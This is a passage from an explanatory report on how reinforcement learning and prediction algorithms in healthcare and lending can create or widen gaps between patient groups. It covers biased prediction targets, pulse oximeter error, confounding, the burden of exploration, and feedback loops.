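| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Selecting patients by chronic conditions instead of cost nearly doubled the share who were Black, and the selected patients still accounted for a large part of total spending. Doctors' judgement made much less difference. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked at random among people with similar scores.

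The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same pattern. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This is strong evidence that the target caused most of the bias, though it doesn't show how much patients' health would improve. A count of chronic conditions can miss illness that no doctor has diagnosed. Black patients in the hospital sample made fewer outpatient visits than White patients (4.3 a year versus 4.9), so even the better target may understate their needs.

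The study compared the algorithm with patients' needs, not with how hospitals had previously chosen patients, so it does not establish amplification in the sense used here. It also examined a risk score, not an RL policy. But a prediction target plays the same role as a reward, and cost would be even worse as a reward than as a target, because a policy rewarded for lowering cost could do well by withholding care.

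Ziad Obermeyer, who led the study, returned to the subject in testimony to the US Congress, *Lowering the Cost of Healthcare* (2025). He said that proper evaluation can catch racial bias, but cited reviews finding that many AI devices authorised by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) come with limited information about their evaluation. He wants the FDA to focus on how well a tool predicts what it is supposed to predict, using new data that represent the whole population. (He co-founded a company that assembles such data.) The 2019 algorithm could have passed such a test, because it predicted costs accurately for both races. Only a test that compared its scores with patients' health would have exposed the problem.

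### Oxygen readings that are too high

Even with the right reward, a policy can respond only to the patient's state as recorded. One recorded measurement is oxygen saturation, the percentage of the blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. Hospitals usually estimate it with a pulse oximeter, a clip that shines light through a finger. Testing arterial blood measures it more directly, but someone has to draw the sample.

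*Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared pulse oximeter readings with blood samples from hospital patients who were receiving extra oxygen. The data included 10,789 pairs of readings from the University of Michigan and 37,308 from a group of other hospitals. In the Michigan data, when the oximeter showed a fairly reassuring oxygen level of 92–96%, the blood sample showed less than 88% in 12% of readings from Black patients and 4% of readings from White patients. In the other hospitals, the rates were 17% and 6%.

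Later studies mostly find a difference in the same direction, but often a smaller one. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* reports hidden shortages in 9.6% of readings from Black children and 5.8% of those from White children. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* lists an intensive-care study of 26,603 adults, with rates of 6.2% for Black patients and 3.6% for White patients. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found the problem outside intensive care too, on the general wards of US veterans' hospitals, where a normal reading gave less reassurance about later readings for Black patients than for White patients.

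*Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, a laboratory study of one manufacturer's devices, criticises recent hospital studies because nearly all of them pool devices from different makers. That is a good reason not to apply one error rate to every oximeter, but it doesn't explain the pattern away, since laboratory tests on healthy volunteers had already shown in 2005 that some oximeters read too high on dark skin. Most hospital studies also use recorded race as a rough proxy for skin colour, which makes it harder to say who is affected and by how much.

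It is less clear how much harm the error does. A systematic review, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, concluded that hidden oxygen shortages are likely more common in Black patients, and that patients who have them do worse. But few studies had tested whether the error itself leads to worse outcomes for Black patients, and their methods differed too much to support a firm conclusion.

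Regulators have moved slowly. The FDA recommended in 2013 that manufacturers test oximeters on people with a range of skin tones. In a study described by Sleep Review, only 25% of the agency's clearance summaries since 2016 contained any term related to race, ethnicity or skin colour. A new FDA draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), would again make only non-binding recommendations. According to MedTech Dive, it recommends at least 150 participants spread across three skin-tone groups. It was still a draft in June 2026, when Chen (2026) published *Pulse Oximeter 510(k) Map*. Better devices would not correct the old records that researchers use to train offline RL policies.

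### From a wrong reading to a missed treatment

Measurement error can lead a hospital to undertreat one group even when it applies the same rule to everyone. Suppose severity is spread evenly from 0 to 10 in two groups of patients, and patients need treatment if their true severity is at least 6. The hospital treats anyone whose recorded severity is at least 6. Group A's records are accurate, but group B's are 2 points too low, so patients in B are treated only if their true severity is at least 8. The hospital therefore treats 40% of group A but only 20% of group B, and half of the patients in B who need treatment don't get it.

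An RL system could do better than this fixed rule, because it learns from what happens to patients. Say the net benefit of treatment equals true severity minus 6, so that treating a patient below 6 does harm. If B makes up a share q of all patients, the average benefit at recorded severity r is

(1 − q)(r − 6) + q(r + 2 − 6) = r − 6 + 2q.

A policy that uses only recorded severity will therefore learn to treat from 6 − 2q upwards.

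| Rule | Cut-off | Treated in A | Treated in B | Treated without need in A | Missed in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 6 | 40% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Learned, groups of equal size | 5 | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Learned, B is a tenth of patients | 5.8 | 42% | 22% | 2% | 18% |

Learning reduces the number of missed patients but leaves the 20-point gap in treatment, because any single cut-off on the recorded scale corresponds to a true severity 2 points higher for B. How learning splits the error between the groups depends on their sizes. When B is small, the policy that does best on average hardly adjusts for B, and almost all of the error stays with B.

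The example assumes that the system learns from true outcomes, such as survival. If it were instead rewarded for keeping the oximeter reading above 92%, the oximeter would supply both the state and the reward. A Black patient whose low oxygen the oximeter missed would then count as a success, and more data from the same device would not correct the mistake. Patients' own reports can cause the same problem, as with pain in the opioid programme.

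### When sicker patients get more treatment

Accurate measurements can still mislead if they leave out something that clinicians knew. Doctors usually give more treatment to the patients who look sickest, and those patients die more often. Treatment can then look harmful in the records even when it helps, a problem called *confounding by severity*.

Imagine 200 patients with the same recorded state. Half are mildly ill and half are severely ill, but only the doctors at the bedside can tell which. Treatment raises survival from 90% to 95% in mild cases and from 50% to 60% in severe ones. The doctors treat 20 of the mild cases and 80 of the severe ones.

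| | Mild | Severe | All in this state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients treated | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Survival with treatment | 95% | 60% | 67% |
| Survival without treatment | 90% | 50% | 82% |

Treatment helps everyone, but treated patients have a survival rate 15 percentage points lower than untreated patients because most of them were severely ill. An algorithm that learns from the last column will recommend against treatment.

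*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) found this problem in intensive care. Doctors treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, partly with fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The researchers used records of 21,189 stays from MIMIC-III, an intensive-care database. Every four hours, the policy could choose among 30 combinations of fluid volume and vasopressor dose. It earned a reward of 1 if the patient left hospital alive and −1 if the patient died.

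The learned policies were biased against aggressive treatment because, as in the example, the model's states mixed sicker patients with healthier ones, who received less treatment and had better outcomes on average. The estimated values point to the same weakness, since a policy of giving no vasopressors and the lowest level of fluids scored about as well as the clinicians did. That is hard to believe for patients in septic shock, whose blood pressure is dangerously low.

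To reduce the bias, Liu and colleagues changed how the model groups patients into states. They gave more weight to the measurements most closely related to treatment and outcome, then sorted the records into 200 states. Patients with and without septic shock ended up in the same state less often, and those who still shared a state had received more similar doses. The resulting policy chose the largest fluid volumes for patients in shock more often than clinicians did, but it still chose the highest vasopressor doses less often than they did.

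That last difference could be leftover confounding or a real improvement. Too much fluid can cause respiratory failure, and studies have linked high vasopressor doses to higher mortality, so less treatment is sometimes better. It is hard to tell the two explanations apart using stored records.

Confounding harms patients but doesn't necessarily widen the gap between groups. If it makes a policy undertreat everyone to the same degree, all groups are harmed equally. It creates a disparity only if the groups differ in at least one of three ways.

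The share of patients whose severe illness goes unrecorded can differ between groups. Suppose that in the example state, 30% of A's patients and 60% of B's are severely ill. Treating no one instead of everyone then lowers survival by 6.5 percentage points in A and 8 in B. Faulty oximeters could produce such a difference in severity, because they place sicker Black patients in the same recorded state as healthier White ones.

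The groups may also differ in how much they benefit from the treatment that the policy withholds. If treatment saves twice as many lives in B, withholding it does twice as much harm there.

Third, clinicians may have responded to severity differently in each group. If doctors had treated half of B's patients regardless of severity, B's records would show the true average benefit of 7.5 points. A policy learned separately for each group would then treat B's patients but not A's, because A's doctors had been better at finding the sickest patients. Knowing that a group received worse care in the past is therefore not enough to predict which way a learned policy will err.

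### Inferring unequal care from clinicians' choices

Because past treatment matters so much, some researchers use RL tools to study clinicians. In *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference*, Jeong, Nayak and colleagues (2024) start from reports that sepsis outcomes are unequal by sex and race. An earlier study they cite found that severely ill women were less likely than men to receive advanced life support, such as mechanical ventilation.

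Their method begins by training a model to imitate how clinicians treated one group, for example men. They then give the model women's records and have it predict the fluids and vasopressors each woman would have received each hour if clinicians had treated her as they treated men. The difference between the predicted and actual treatment is their estimate of unequal care. Jeong and colleagues designed the analysis for 9,306 intensive-care patients in MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the same database, and 54,594 sepsis patients from a network of 12 hospitals in New England. They planned to compare patients by sex, ethnicity, insurance plan and the treatment guidelines in force at the time.

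This approach can be used without deciding what the best treatment was, but the recorded state must include what clinicians were responding to. If women in the data were less severely ill in a way the records don't capture, the model would show unequal care even though clinicians were responding to patients' needs.

Measurement error can also hide a real difference. The patient data include pulse oximeter readings, so the method may match a Black patient with a White patient who has a similar reading but whose oxygen is actually higher. If both received the same treatment, the comparison would find no disparity even though the Black patient needed more. The data also include oxygen saturation measured in blood samples, which could reveal some of these cases.

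### Too few records

Some groups have accurate records but not enough of them. This can be hard to notice in a large study, because an RL model divides its data among many combinations of states and actions. Liu and colleagues had 335,703 four-hour steps, but with 200 states and 30 actions, that averages about 56 steps for each of the 6,000 combinations. For a group that makes up a tenth of patients, the average falls to between five and six, and rare treatments would have fewer still.

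Suppose 65% of patients survive on one treatment and 60% on another, and a system picks whichever has the higher survival rate in its records, choosing at random if they tie. With records of 56 patients on each treatment, it will pick the worse one about 29% of the time. With six on each, it will do so about 43% of the time, which is only slightly better than tossing a coin. Having so few records also makes it hard to check afterwards whether the policy works for that group.

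Researchers usually avoid this by learning one policy from everyone's records. This works well if the groups respond alike, but otherwise the larger group mostly determines what treatment the smaller one receives. If a treatment raises survival by 5 percentage points in 95% of patients and lowers it by 10 in the other 5%, it still looks beneficial overall, with an average gain of 4.25 points. Liu and colleagues' method identifies actions that are rare or absent in the records. Running that check separately for each group would show where a policy depends on evidence from patients in other groups.

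Prediction models give some idea of how large the resulting differences can be. *A Roadmap for Boosting Model Generalizability for Predicting Hospital Encounters for Asthma* (Luo, 2022) describes three models that find asthma patients for care management, much like the programme in the cost study. They performed up to 8% worse on Black patients. Luo notes that models often do much worse on small groups, but the choice of target may also contribute here, because the models predict emergency visits and hospital stays for asthma, which depend on access to care as well as on illness.

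Adding data from more patients in the same places may not fill the gap. In the 2025 testimony, Obermeyer said that most tools are trained on people near academic medical centres in Boston, Rochester and San Francisco. Patients elsewhere can differ in how they reach care and in what their hospitals record. When Luo's team moved simplified versions of the asthma models between health systems and retrained them on local data, the models performed up to 4.1% worse than those built for each site.

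Luo proposes training a second model for patient groups on which the first performs badly. The second model is trained on all patients, but with several copies of each record from those groups, so that errors on them count for more. Everyone else keeps the first model and loses nothing. Copying records adds no new information, so if only six patients in a group ever received a treatment, the second model still has evidence from only those six.

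## Which patients bear the cost while an algorithm learns?

The gaps described so far come from the objective or from faulty records. An algorithm that learns online can create another gap, because it has to try treatments on people before anyone knows which works best. PowerED, the opioid programme, assigned its earliest patients a type of contact at random. Choosing an uncertain option to learn about it is called *exploration*. Some patients receive options that turn out to be worse than the alternatives, and mostly later patients benefit from what the algorithm learns.

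Regret, the reward lost by not having taken the best action from the start, measures this cost. Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, divide it between groups. If μ is a treatment's average benefit, the *group regret* of g after T patients is

R_g(T) = the expected sum, over the patients from g, of μ(best treatment available) − μ(treatment given).

Group regrets add up to total regret, so an algorithm that minimises the total can put the cost on anyone.

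### Why one group can end up doing all the exploring

The simplest example in Baek and Farias's paper has two groups of equal size and three treatments. Patients in group A can take treatment 1 or 2, and patients in group B can take treatment 1 or 3. In medicine, an allergy or another drug the patient takes might restrict the options this way. Treatments 1, 2 and 3 have average benefits of 0, 0.5 and 0.7, and individual results vary with a standard deviation of 1. At the start, nobody knows that treatment 1 is the worst option for everyone.

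To rule out treatment 1 for a group, the algorithm must give it often enough to tell it apart from that group's best treatment. In the long run this takes about 2 ln T / d² trials, where d is the difference in average benefit. Since d is 0.5 in group A and 0.7 in group B, A needs about 8 ln T trials and B about 4.1 ln T. A trial in one group also informs the other, so 8 ln T trials in total are enough for both. Each trial loses an average benefit of 0.5 in A and 0.7 in B, so the total loss is smallest if the algorithm runs them all in A.

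| Regret, in multiples of ln T | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 4.0 | 2.9 | 6.9 |
| Shared data, lowest total regret | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Shared data, Nash bargaining | 3.0 | 1.4 | 4.4 |

When the groups share data, B no longer loses anything while the algorithm learns, but A loses as much as it would without sharing. A is therefore not harmed in the sense used earlier. The gap between the groups is still wider than it would be without sharing, because B had the better treatment to begin with and now also gets the whole benefit of the shared data.

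A standard *upper-confidence-bound* (UCB) method can produce this outcome without being programmed to. It adds a margin for uncertainty to each treatment's estimated benefit and picks the treatment with the highest total, or bound. The margin shrinks each time the treatment is tried and grows slowly in between. Whenever the bound for treatment 1 rises above 0.5, the next patient from A gets it and the bound drops again. The bound would have to reach 0.7 before a patient from B got the treatment, which almost never happens once the algorithm has some data. In Baek and Farias's 500 simulations of 3,000 patients each, B's average regret stopped rising after about 200 patients, while A's kept rising.

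They prove that the pattern is general. If one group's best available treatment is worse than every other group's, any policy with the lowest possible long-run total regret, including the UCB method they study, leaves that group with no gain from shared data. They call this result arbitrarily unfair because their fairness score adds up the logarithms of the groups' gains, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The label sounds worse than the result is, since it applies even when a group merely breaks even. The groups' interests also don't always conflict. If treatment 1 were the best option for A, A's patients would receive it anyway, and B would benefit from their data without making anyone worse off.

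### Splitting the cost by bargaining

Baek and Farias's remedy treats the groups as parties bargaining over the gains from sharing data. As in the earlier budget example, the algorithm maximises Nash welfare, but it multiplies the groups' *gains*, meaning the regret each group avoids compared with learning alone. John Nash showed in 1950 that only this solution meets four conditions:

- No group could gain more without another gaining less.
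- Groups in identical positions get identical gains.
- The units used to measure benefit make no difference.
- Removing an option that the groups would not have chosen changes nothing.

In the example, bargaining moves about a quarter of the trials of treatment 1 to group B. This raises total regret by 10% in the long run, and raised it by 4.7% in the 3,000-patient simulation. The algorithm keeps estimating each group's fair share of the trials as patients arrive. If a UCB method would pick some treatment for any of the groups, and the new patient's own group has tried that treatment less than its fair share, the patient gets it. Otherwise the patient gets the treatment with the best results so far.

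A doctor might reasonably object that the algorithm keeps giving treatment 1 to some patients in B after it has enough evidence to rule it out for them. Each of these patients loses 0.5 + 0.2 so that a patient in A can avoid losing 0.5. That may be a fair division between groups, but it is hard to justify to the person receiving the treatment.

The price of fairness here is the share of the total gain from pooling that the bargain gives up, which is 14% in the example. Baek and Farias prove that it is at most

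1 − r(2√G − 1)/G,

where G is the number of groups. To find r, take the largest gain each group could get without leaving another worse off than it would be alone, and divide the smallest of these by the largest. With two groups and r = 1, the price is at most 9%. With r = 0.1, the limit is 91%, which is hardly a guarantee. In randomly generated problems the median price was low, falling from 7.3% with three groups to 1.5% with fifty. In deliberately lopsided problems it rose from 33% to 52%.

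### Warfarin doses

Baek and Farias also apply the method to warfarin, a blood thinner. The best dose can differ tenfold between patients, and a wrong dose can do serious harm. They use records of about 5,700 patients from nine countries, for whom doctors had found the right dose by trial and error. The algorithm chooses a low dose (under 3 mg a day), a medium one (3–7 mg) or a high one (over 7 mg), based on characteristics such as age, weight and two genes. The reward is 1 if the dose is right. The table shows regret in multiples of ln T, with patients grouped first by race (which the paper labels only A, B and C) and then by age. The last column shows how each group's gain over learning alone changes when bargaining replaces the policy with the lowest total regret.

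| Group | Learning alone | Lowest total regret | Bargaining | Change in gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race A | 25.6 | 1.9 | 0.0 | +8.0% |
| Race B | 74.8 | 5.6 | 25.4 | −28.6% |
| Race C | 78.6 | 71.1 | 54.0 | +223.7% |
| All races | 179.1 | 78.6 | 79.4 | −0.8% |
| Under 70 | 164.7 | 151.6 | 149.3 | +17.6% |
| 70 and over | 78.0 | 23.2 | 29.3 | −11.3% |
| All ages | 242.8 | 174.8 | 178.7 | −5.7% |

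Under the policy with the lowest total regret, group C bears 71.1 of the 78.6 units of regret. Bargaining reduces this to 54.0 of 79.4 units and more than triples group C's gain, while the total gain falls by only 0.8%. When patients are grouped by age, bargaining changes the groups' results less and lowers the total gain more.

Bargaining still leaves the burden unequal. C bears about two-thirds of it, while group A's share falls from very little to none. A would have had only 25.6 units of regret on its own, so it has less to gain from sharing than the others. Bargaining maximises the product of the groups' gains, and a given loss lowers that product more when it falls on a group with a small gain. Some of C's burden may also reflect its size, because the calculation for the lowest-regret policy divided the regret of each type of patient among the races according to how many patients of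 that type each race had.

Baek and Farias got these figures by fitting a model to the records, assuming it was correct, and calculating what regret would be in the very long run. They didn't run or simulate a trial.

### When one group's presence hurts another

In Baek and Farias's first example, sharing at worst leaves a group no better off. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) shows that sharing can also leave a group worse off. The paper's example is about drivers and two bridges, but it works equally well with two drugs. In the drug version, 95% of patients can take only drug 1. Of the other 5%, most can take only drug 2, but one in twenty can take either.

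When two drugs look about equally good, a UCB method picks the one it has less data on. With the majority present, that is drug 2, so the minority patients who have a choice get drug 2. If the algorithm treated only the minority, it would have less data on drug 1 and would give them drug 1. The majority's presence therefore hurts the minority if drug 1 is better and helps it if drug 2 is better. Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can get close to the better result in both cases. In their proof, the drugs differ by 1/√T, which is too small to detect reliably with T patients.

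The harm in this example is tiny. Only about 25 of the 10,000 patients have a choice of drug, and the drugs' success rates differ by one percentage point, so the minority loses at most a quarter of one successful treatment. The harm also depends on patients being sharply divided. Raghavan and colleagues show that it essentially disappears if patients' characteristics vary enough, because an algorithm can then get the missing information while giving each patient whatever treatment currently looks best. Their proof adds a little random variation to every characteristic, which is realistic for weight or blood pressure but not for carrying a gene variant. It also assumes that the same characteristics predict the same response in both groups.

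### Do long-run results matter in a small trial?

Baek and Farias call the two-bridge example "somewhat pathological" because the difference between the options shrinks as the number of users, T, grows. If the difference stays fixed, the algorithm eventually finds the better option, and in the long run the majority can only help. They are right about the long run, but a trial can end before the algorithm finds the better option. With 400 patients, 1/√T is five percentage points, which doctors would care about and a trial of this size could easily miss.

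The same problem affects their own results. For 300 patients, the long-run warfarin formula gives a total regret of 78.6 × ln 300, or about 448 correct doses lost. That is more than the number of patients, so the formula doesn't describe a trial that small. In the example with three treatments, B's regret levelled off only after about 200 patients, so a trial of 200 would have ended just as B stopped sharing the burden of learning. The treatments in that example also differ by half a standard deviation or more. If the differences were a fifth as large, learning would take roughly 25 times as many patients.

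The theorem shows which group is likely to bear more of the burden of exploration eventually, but not how that burden will be divided during a trial of a few hundred people. The order of enrolment may matter more in such a trial. If one group mostly joins in the early weeks, when the algorithm has the least data, the algorithm could do most of its exploring on that group, even if the group's best treatment works as well as any other group's.

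Trials of phone apps are different because the algorithm makes many decisions about each person. The Oralytics trial, which sent prompts to encourage better toothbrushing, enrolled only 79 people but made 140 decisions for each, about 11,000 in all.

### Pooling patients or learning from each one separately

With so many decisions per person, an app can learn a separate policy for each user or *pool* everyone's data. Separate learning prevents anyone from benefiting from another person's exploration, but each user then has to try every option. Pooling reduces that burden but risks fitting the policy to the majority.

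StayWell, a 60-day programme of text messages for depression and anxiety, used an algorithm that learned from each person separately. In *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning*, Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues (2025) compared it with randomly chosen messages and with mood monitoring alone in 1,121 adults. Symptoms fell in all three groups, with no significant difference between them. The algorithm had seven message options (including no message) and three times of day, so in 60 days it could try each combination fewer than three times on average. The researchers suggest that pooling data across participants might have worked better.

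A post hoc analysis also found that people with milder depression improved by 1.2 points more with the algorithm than with random messages (p = 0.028), while people with more severe depression did not. If this difference is real, learning separately helped those who needed it least, but it is one significant result among several exploratory comparisons.

Oralytics pooled all its data. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, used data from 72 participants to simulate the trial with and without pooling. The average brushing score was 69.72 with pooling and 69.38 without. The cutoff for the lowest quarter of participants was 43.05 with pooling and 43.02 without, a difference well within the margin of error. Pooling therefore helped slightly on average but made no detectable difference to the cutoff. *MiWaves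 Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2024), on the design of an app for young adults who use cannabis, similarly compared candidate algorithms partly by how the lowest-scoring quarter of simulated participants did. This check is a useful safeguard, but the lowest quarter may include patients from every group, so it can miss a gap between groups.

The largest trial of pooled learning is PEARL, which sent Fitbit users daily messages encouraging them to walk more. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, randomised 13,463 people and analysed 7,711. After two months, the algorithm had added 210 steps a day compared with no messages (p = 0.01), but its advantage over random messages was not significant. PEARL chose some messages at random for everyone, which spreads deliberate exploration much more evenly than a UCB method does. But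 86% of the people analysed were women, and the paper doesn't report steps by sex, age or any other patient group.

*Learning to Call* (2025) reports a two-week field trial of calls to mothers, in which women answered 46.3% of calls with an algorithm that shared information between them and 44.8% without it. Most of the closer analysis excluded women who always or never answered, but the roughly 7% who never answered may be most at risk of falling behind.

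None of these trials compared the two approaches in real patients, so it is unclear whether pooling widens gaps. Its effect should depend on whether the groups need different treatments. Li and Brunskill (2026), in *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions*, point out that a treatment can help some people more than others and still be the best choice for everyone. In a depression trial that compared a drug, psychotherapy and both together, they found no evidence that personalising would improve results. They also note that finding the best treatment for each subgroup generally takes much more data than finding the best one overall. If one treatment is best for everyone, learning separately means that some patients in every group receive worse treatments while the algorithm reaches the same answer for each group.

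Pooling also makes it harder to check the results for each group. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of statistical problems in the field, explains that when data are pooled, one patient's treatment depends on what happened to earlier patients. Standard methods that treat patients as independent can therefore make an estimate look more certain than it is.

An algorithm can also combine the two approaches. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes a forthcoming trial of an app that encourages physical activity. Each participant will have an individual algorithm that starts from the results of an earlier trial in cardiac rehabilitation patients, in which a suggestion to be active was randomly sent or withheld twice a day. The earlier patients have thus already done much of the exploring. Participants unlike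 those patients would start from less accurate estimates and would have to do more exploring of their own to correct them.

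## How can a small gap grow when a system learns from its own decisions?

Hospitals and app developers periodically retrain their models on new records, which the models' own decisions helped produce. People who get poor results from an app may delete it, so the next version learns from fewer people like them. Patients with a low risk score may get fewer tests, so if they are ill, their records are less likely to show it. Patients who go without treatment may get worse. Any of these changes can make the next model work less well for the same group, even if the original gap arose by chance.

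### How a group shrinks

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, worked out what happens when people can leave. One of their examples is a speech recogniser that makes more errors with minority accents. Speakers with those accents give up on it, and the next version, trained on the remaining users, does even worse for them. From one round to the next, the number of users from group g changes as

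n_g(t + 1) = n_g(t) · ν(R_g(t)) + b_g.

Here R_g is the group's average error, ν is the share of users who stay (which falls as error rises), and b_g is the number of new users. In each round, the developers train the model to minimise average error across its current users, so a larger group has more influence.

The simplest example in the paper can be recast as an app that sends everyone a daily medication reminder at the same time. Group A prefers 11:00 and group B prefers 13:00. A user's error is the square of the number of hours between the reminder and their preferred time. Each month, a share e^(−error) of users stay and 1,000 new users join each group. The average error is lowest when the reminder goes out at the average of all users' preferred times, which is noon if the groups are equal in size. Both groups then have an error of 1, 37% of users stay each month, and each group settles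 at about 1,580 people.

Now suppose that A happens to have 1,800 users and B 1,400.

| Month | Users in A | Users in B | Error for A | Error for B | Share of A staying | Share of B staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,800 | 1,400 | 0.77 | 1.27 | 47% | 28% |
| 1 | 1,840 | 1,390 | 0.75 | 1.29 | 47% | 27% |
| 2 | 1,870 | 1,380 | 0.72 | 1.32 | 49% | 27% |
| 3 | 1,910 | 1,370 | 0.70 | 1.36 | 50% | 26% |
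| 10 | 2,360 | 1,240 | 0.48 | 1.72 | 62% | 18% |
| 20 | 4,390 | 1,090 | 0.16 | 2.56 | 85% | 8% |

In the first three months, the difference in size between A and B grows by about 10% a month, but little seems to change. By month 20 the reminder goes out at 11:24, and B has fallen from 44% of users to 20%. B still gains as many new users as A every month, but almost all of B's new users leave. Over the same period the average error across all users falls from 0.98 to 0.64, so a developer who watched only the average would think the app was improving.

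### When the balance tips

Near the balanced point, each month multiplies a small difference in size between two such groups by

ν(R) + |ν′(R)| · c / 2,

where ν′(R) is how quickly retention changes with error, and c measures how strongly a change that helps one group hurts the other. The first term counts the extra users who simply stay. The second counts the people A keeps, and B loses, because the model has moved towards A. In the app, ν and |ν′| are both 0.37 and c is 4, so the multiplier is 1.10. The balance is unstable whenever the multiplier is above 1. Hashimoto and colleagues prove the equivalent condition for k equal groups, which is c > k(1 − ν)/|ν′|. The right-hand side is about 3.4 here.

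By the same condition, the loop would stop if the app could send each group its reminder at a different time. Helping A would then no longer hurt B, so c would be zero and the difference would fade. High turnover can also stop the loop. If users were one and a half times as sensitive to error, only 22% of them would stay when the system is at the balanced point. Most users would then be newcomers, who join both groups equally, so the difference would shrink by about 11% a month.

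A gap can develop even when a system starts out fair. In one of the paper's simulations, two groups began with the same size and nearly the same accuracy, but in most runs random variation led to a rapid loss of accuracy for one group after about 300 rounds. A hospital that retrained monthly would take 25 years to reach that point. Some feedback loops eventually level off. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a simulated recommender system whose decisions changed people's later behaviour. Its model started out unbiased and drifted until its errors settled at about 0.2, in opposite directions for the two groups.

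### Protecting a group without knowing who is in it

App developers often don't know their users' race or education, so they can't directly give a shrinking group more weight. Hashimoto and colleagues propose *distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO), which doesn't need group labels. Ordinary training minimises the average error over current users, whereas DRO minimises the highest average error that reweighting those users, within a limit, could produce.

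The developer sets the limit by choosing α, the smallest share of users that a protected group might make up. The reweighted population can then differ from the real one by a chi-squared distance of up to (1/α − 1)². For any group with at least that share of users, the average error is no higher than the worst-case error that DRO minimises. In practice, training leaves out users whose error is below some cut-off η and minimises the average of (error − η)² over the rest, so the worst-served users count most.

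In the reminder app with α = 20%, the least favourable reweighting puts all the weight on whichever group has the larger error, so the best time is noon. After one month, the difference in group size falls from 400 to about 150. Acting early raises the average error only from 0.98 to 1.00, whereas moving the reminder back to noon in month 20 would raise it from 0.64 to 1.00.

The paper also reports a test in which crowd workers copied out tweets in African-American English or Standard American English using an autocomplete tool, then rated the tool and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used 1,000 of these responses to simulate later rounds. DRO raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and its retention from 70% to 85%, with a slight loss for the majority. The ratings and stated intentions came from real people, but the departures were simulated.

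DRO's main weakness is that it cannot distinguish a badly served minority from bad data. With α = 20%, if 1% of the app's users had mistyped their preferred time, the worst-case reweighting could give those users up to 41% of the weight. Medical records contain many such errors, as well as patients whose outcomes no model could have predicted. DRO can also protect the unlucky members of a group that does well on average. Hashimoto and colleagues themselves call it unsuitable for high-stakes uses such as loans and admissions, where the people it protects may not be those who have historically faced discrimination.

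### When a fairness rule backfires

If group labels are available, an institution could instead apply a criterion such as demographic parity in every round. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) showed that this can hurt the group it is meant to protect.

Their example is a bank that lends to people above a cut-off credit score. Repaying a loan raises a person's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, so a loan helps on average only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. The average score in a group changes by

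Δμ = Σ π(x) · τ(x) · Δ(x),

where π(x) is the share of the group with score x, τ(x) is the chance that someone with that score gets a loan, and Δ(x) is the expected change in a borrower's score.

Suppose the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. To maximise profit, it lends only to applicants whose chance of repaying is above 80%, so its loans raise scores on average. If the bank must also meet demographic parity and the group with lower scores is small, the cheapest way to comply is to leave lending to the large group almost unchanged and lower the cut-off for the small one. Some of the new borrowers will probably default and end up worse off.

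Liu and colleagues simulated this with 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. Demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers, but equal opportunity did not. When a default cost the bank ten times what a repaid loan earned, neither rule lowered that average. In other settings, though, equal opportunity also causes harm, and it can give the disadvantaged group fewer loans than profit maximisation would.

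A similar problem could arise in medicine if equal rates of surgery meant operating on patients for whom the risks outweigh the benefits. But there are two reasons to expect fairness rules to do better in care than in this model. The model assumes that people who are refused a loan stay where they were, whereas untreated patients often get worse. Its basic version also assumes that scores are accurate. Liu and colleagues show that if a bank underestimates one group's scores, fairness rules cause harm in fewer situations, because people just below the cut-off are better candidates than they appear. Patients whose oximeters read too high are in a similar position, because they need care more than their readings suggest.

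One proposal is to drop the fairness rule and directly maximise the disadvantaged group's improvement, with a cap on how much profit the bank gives up. This avoids harmful loans only if the bank can predict who will benefit.

### Fair every year but unfair overall

Checking fairness in a single round can also mislead. *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) describes simulations that Srinivasan ran with D'Amour and other colleagues, extending the lending example over many rounds. A bank that equalised true positive rates in every round did not equalise them over the whole period.

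The same can happen with counselling calls. Suppose a programme reaches half of the patients who would benefit in its first year and 90% in its second, with identical rates for groups A and B. If 100 such patients from A come in the first year and 300 in the second, the programme reaches 320 of 400, or 80%. If 300 come from B in the first year and 100 in the second, it reaches 240 of 400, or 60%. Each annual check would show equal opportunity, but B does worse over the two years because more of its patients came in the first year, when the programme reached a smaller share of them.

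### Learning to plan for the loop

An RL algorithm could learn how a population responds to its decisions and plan ahead. *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics* (Yin, Raab and colleagues, 2023) treats the make-up of the population as the state and a decision rule, such as a cut-off for each group, as the action. It presents two algorithms that aim to maximise total reward over a fixed number of steps while keeping total disparity within a limit.

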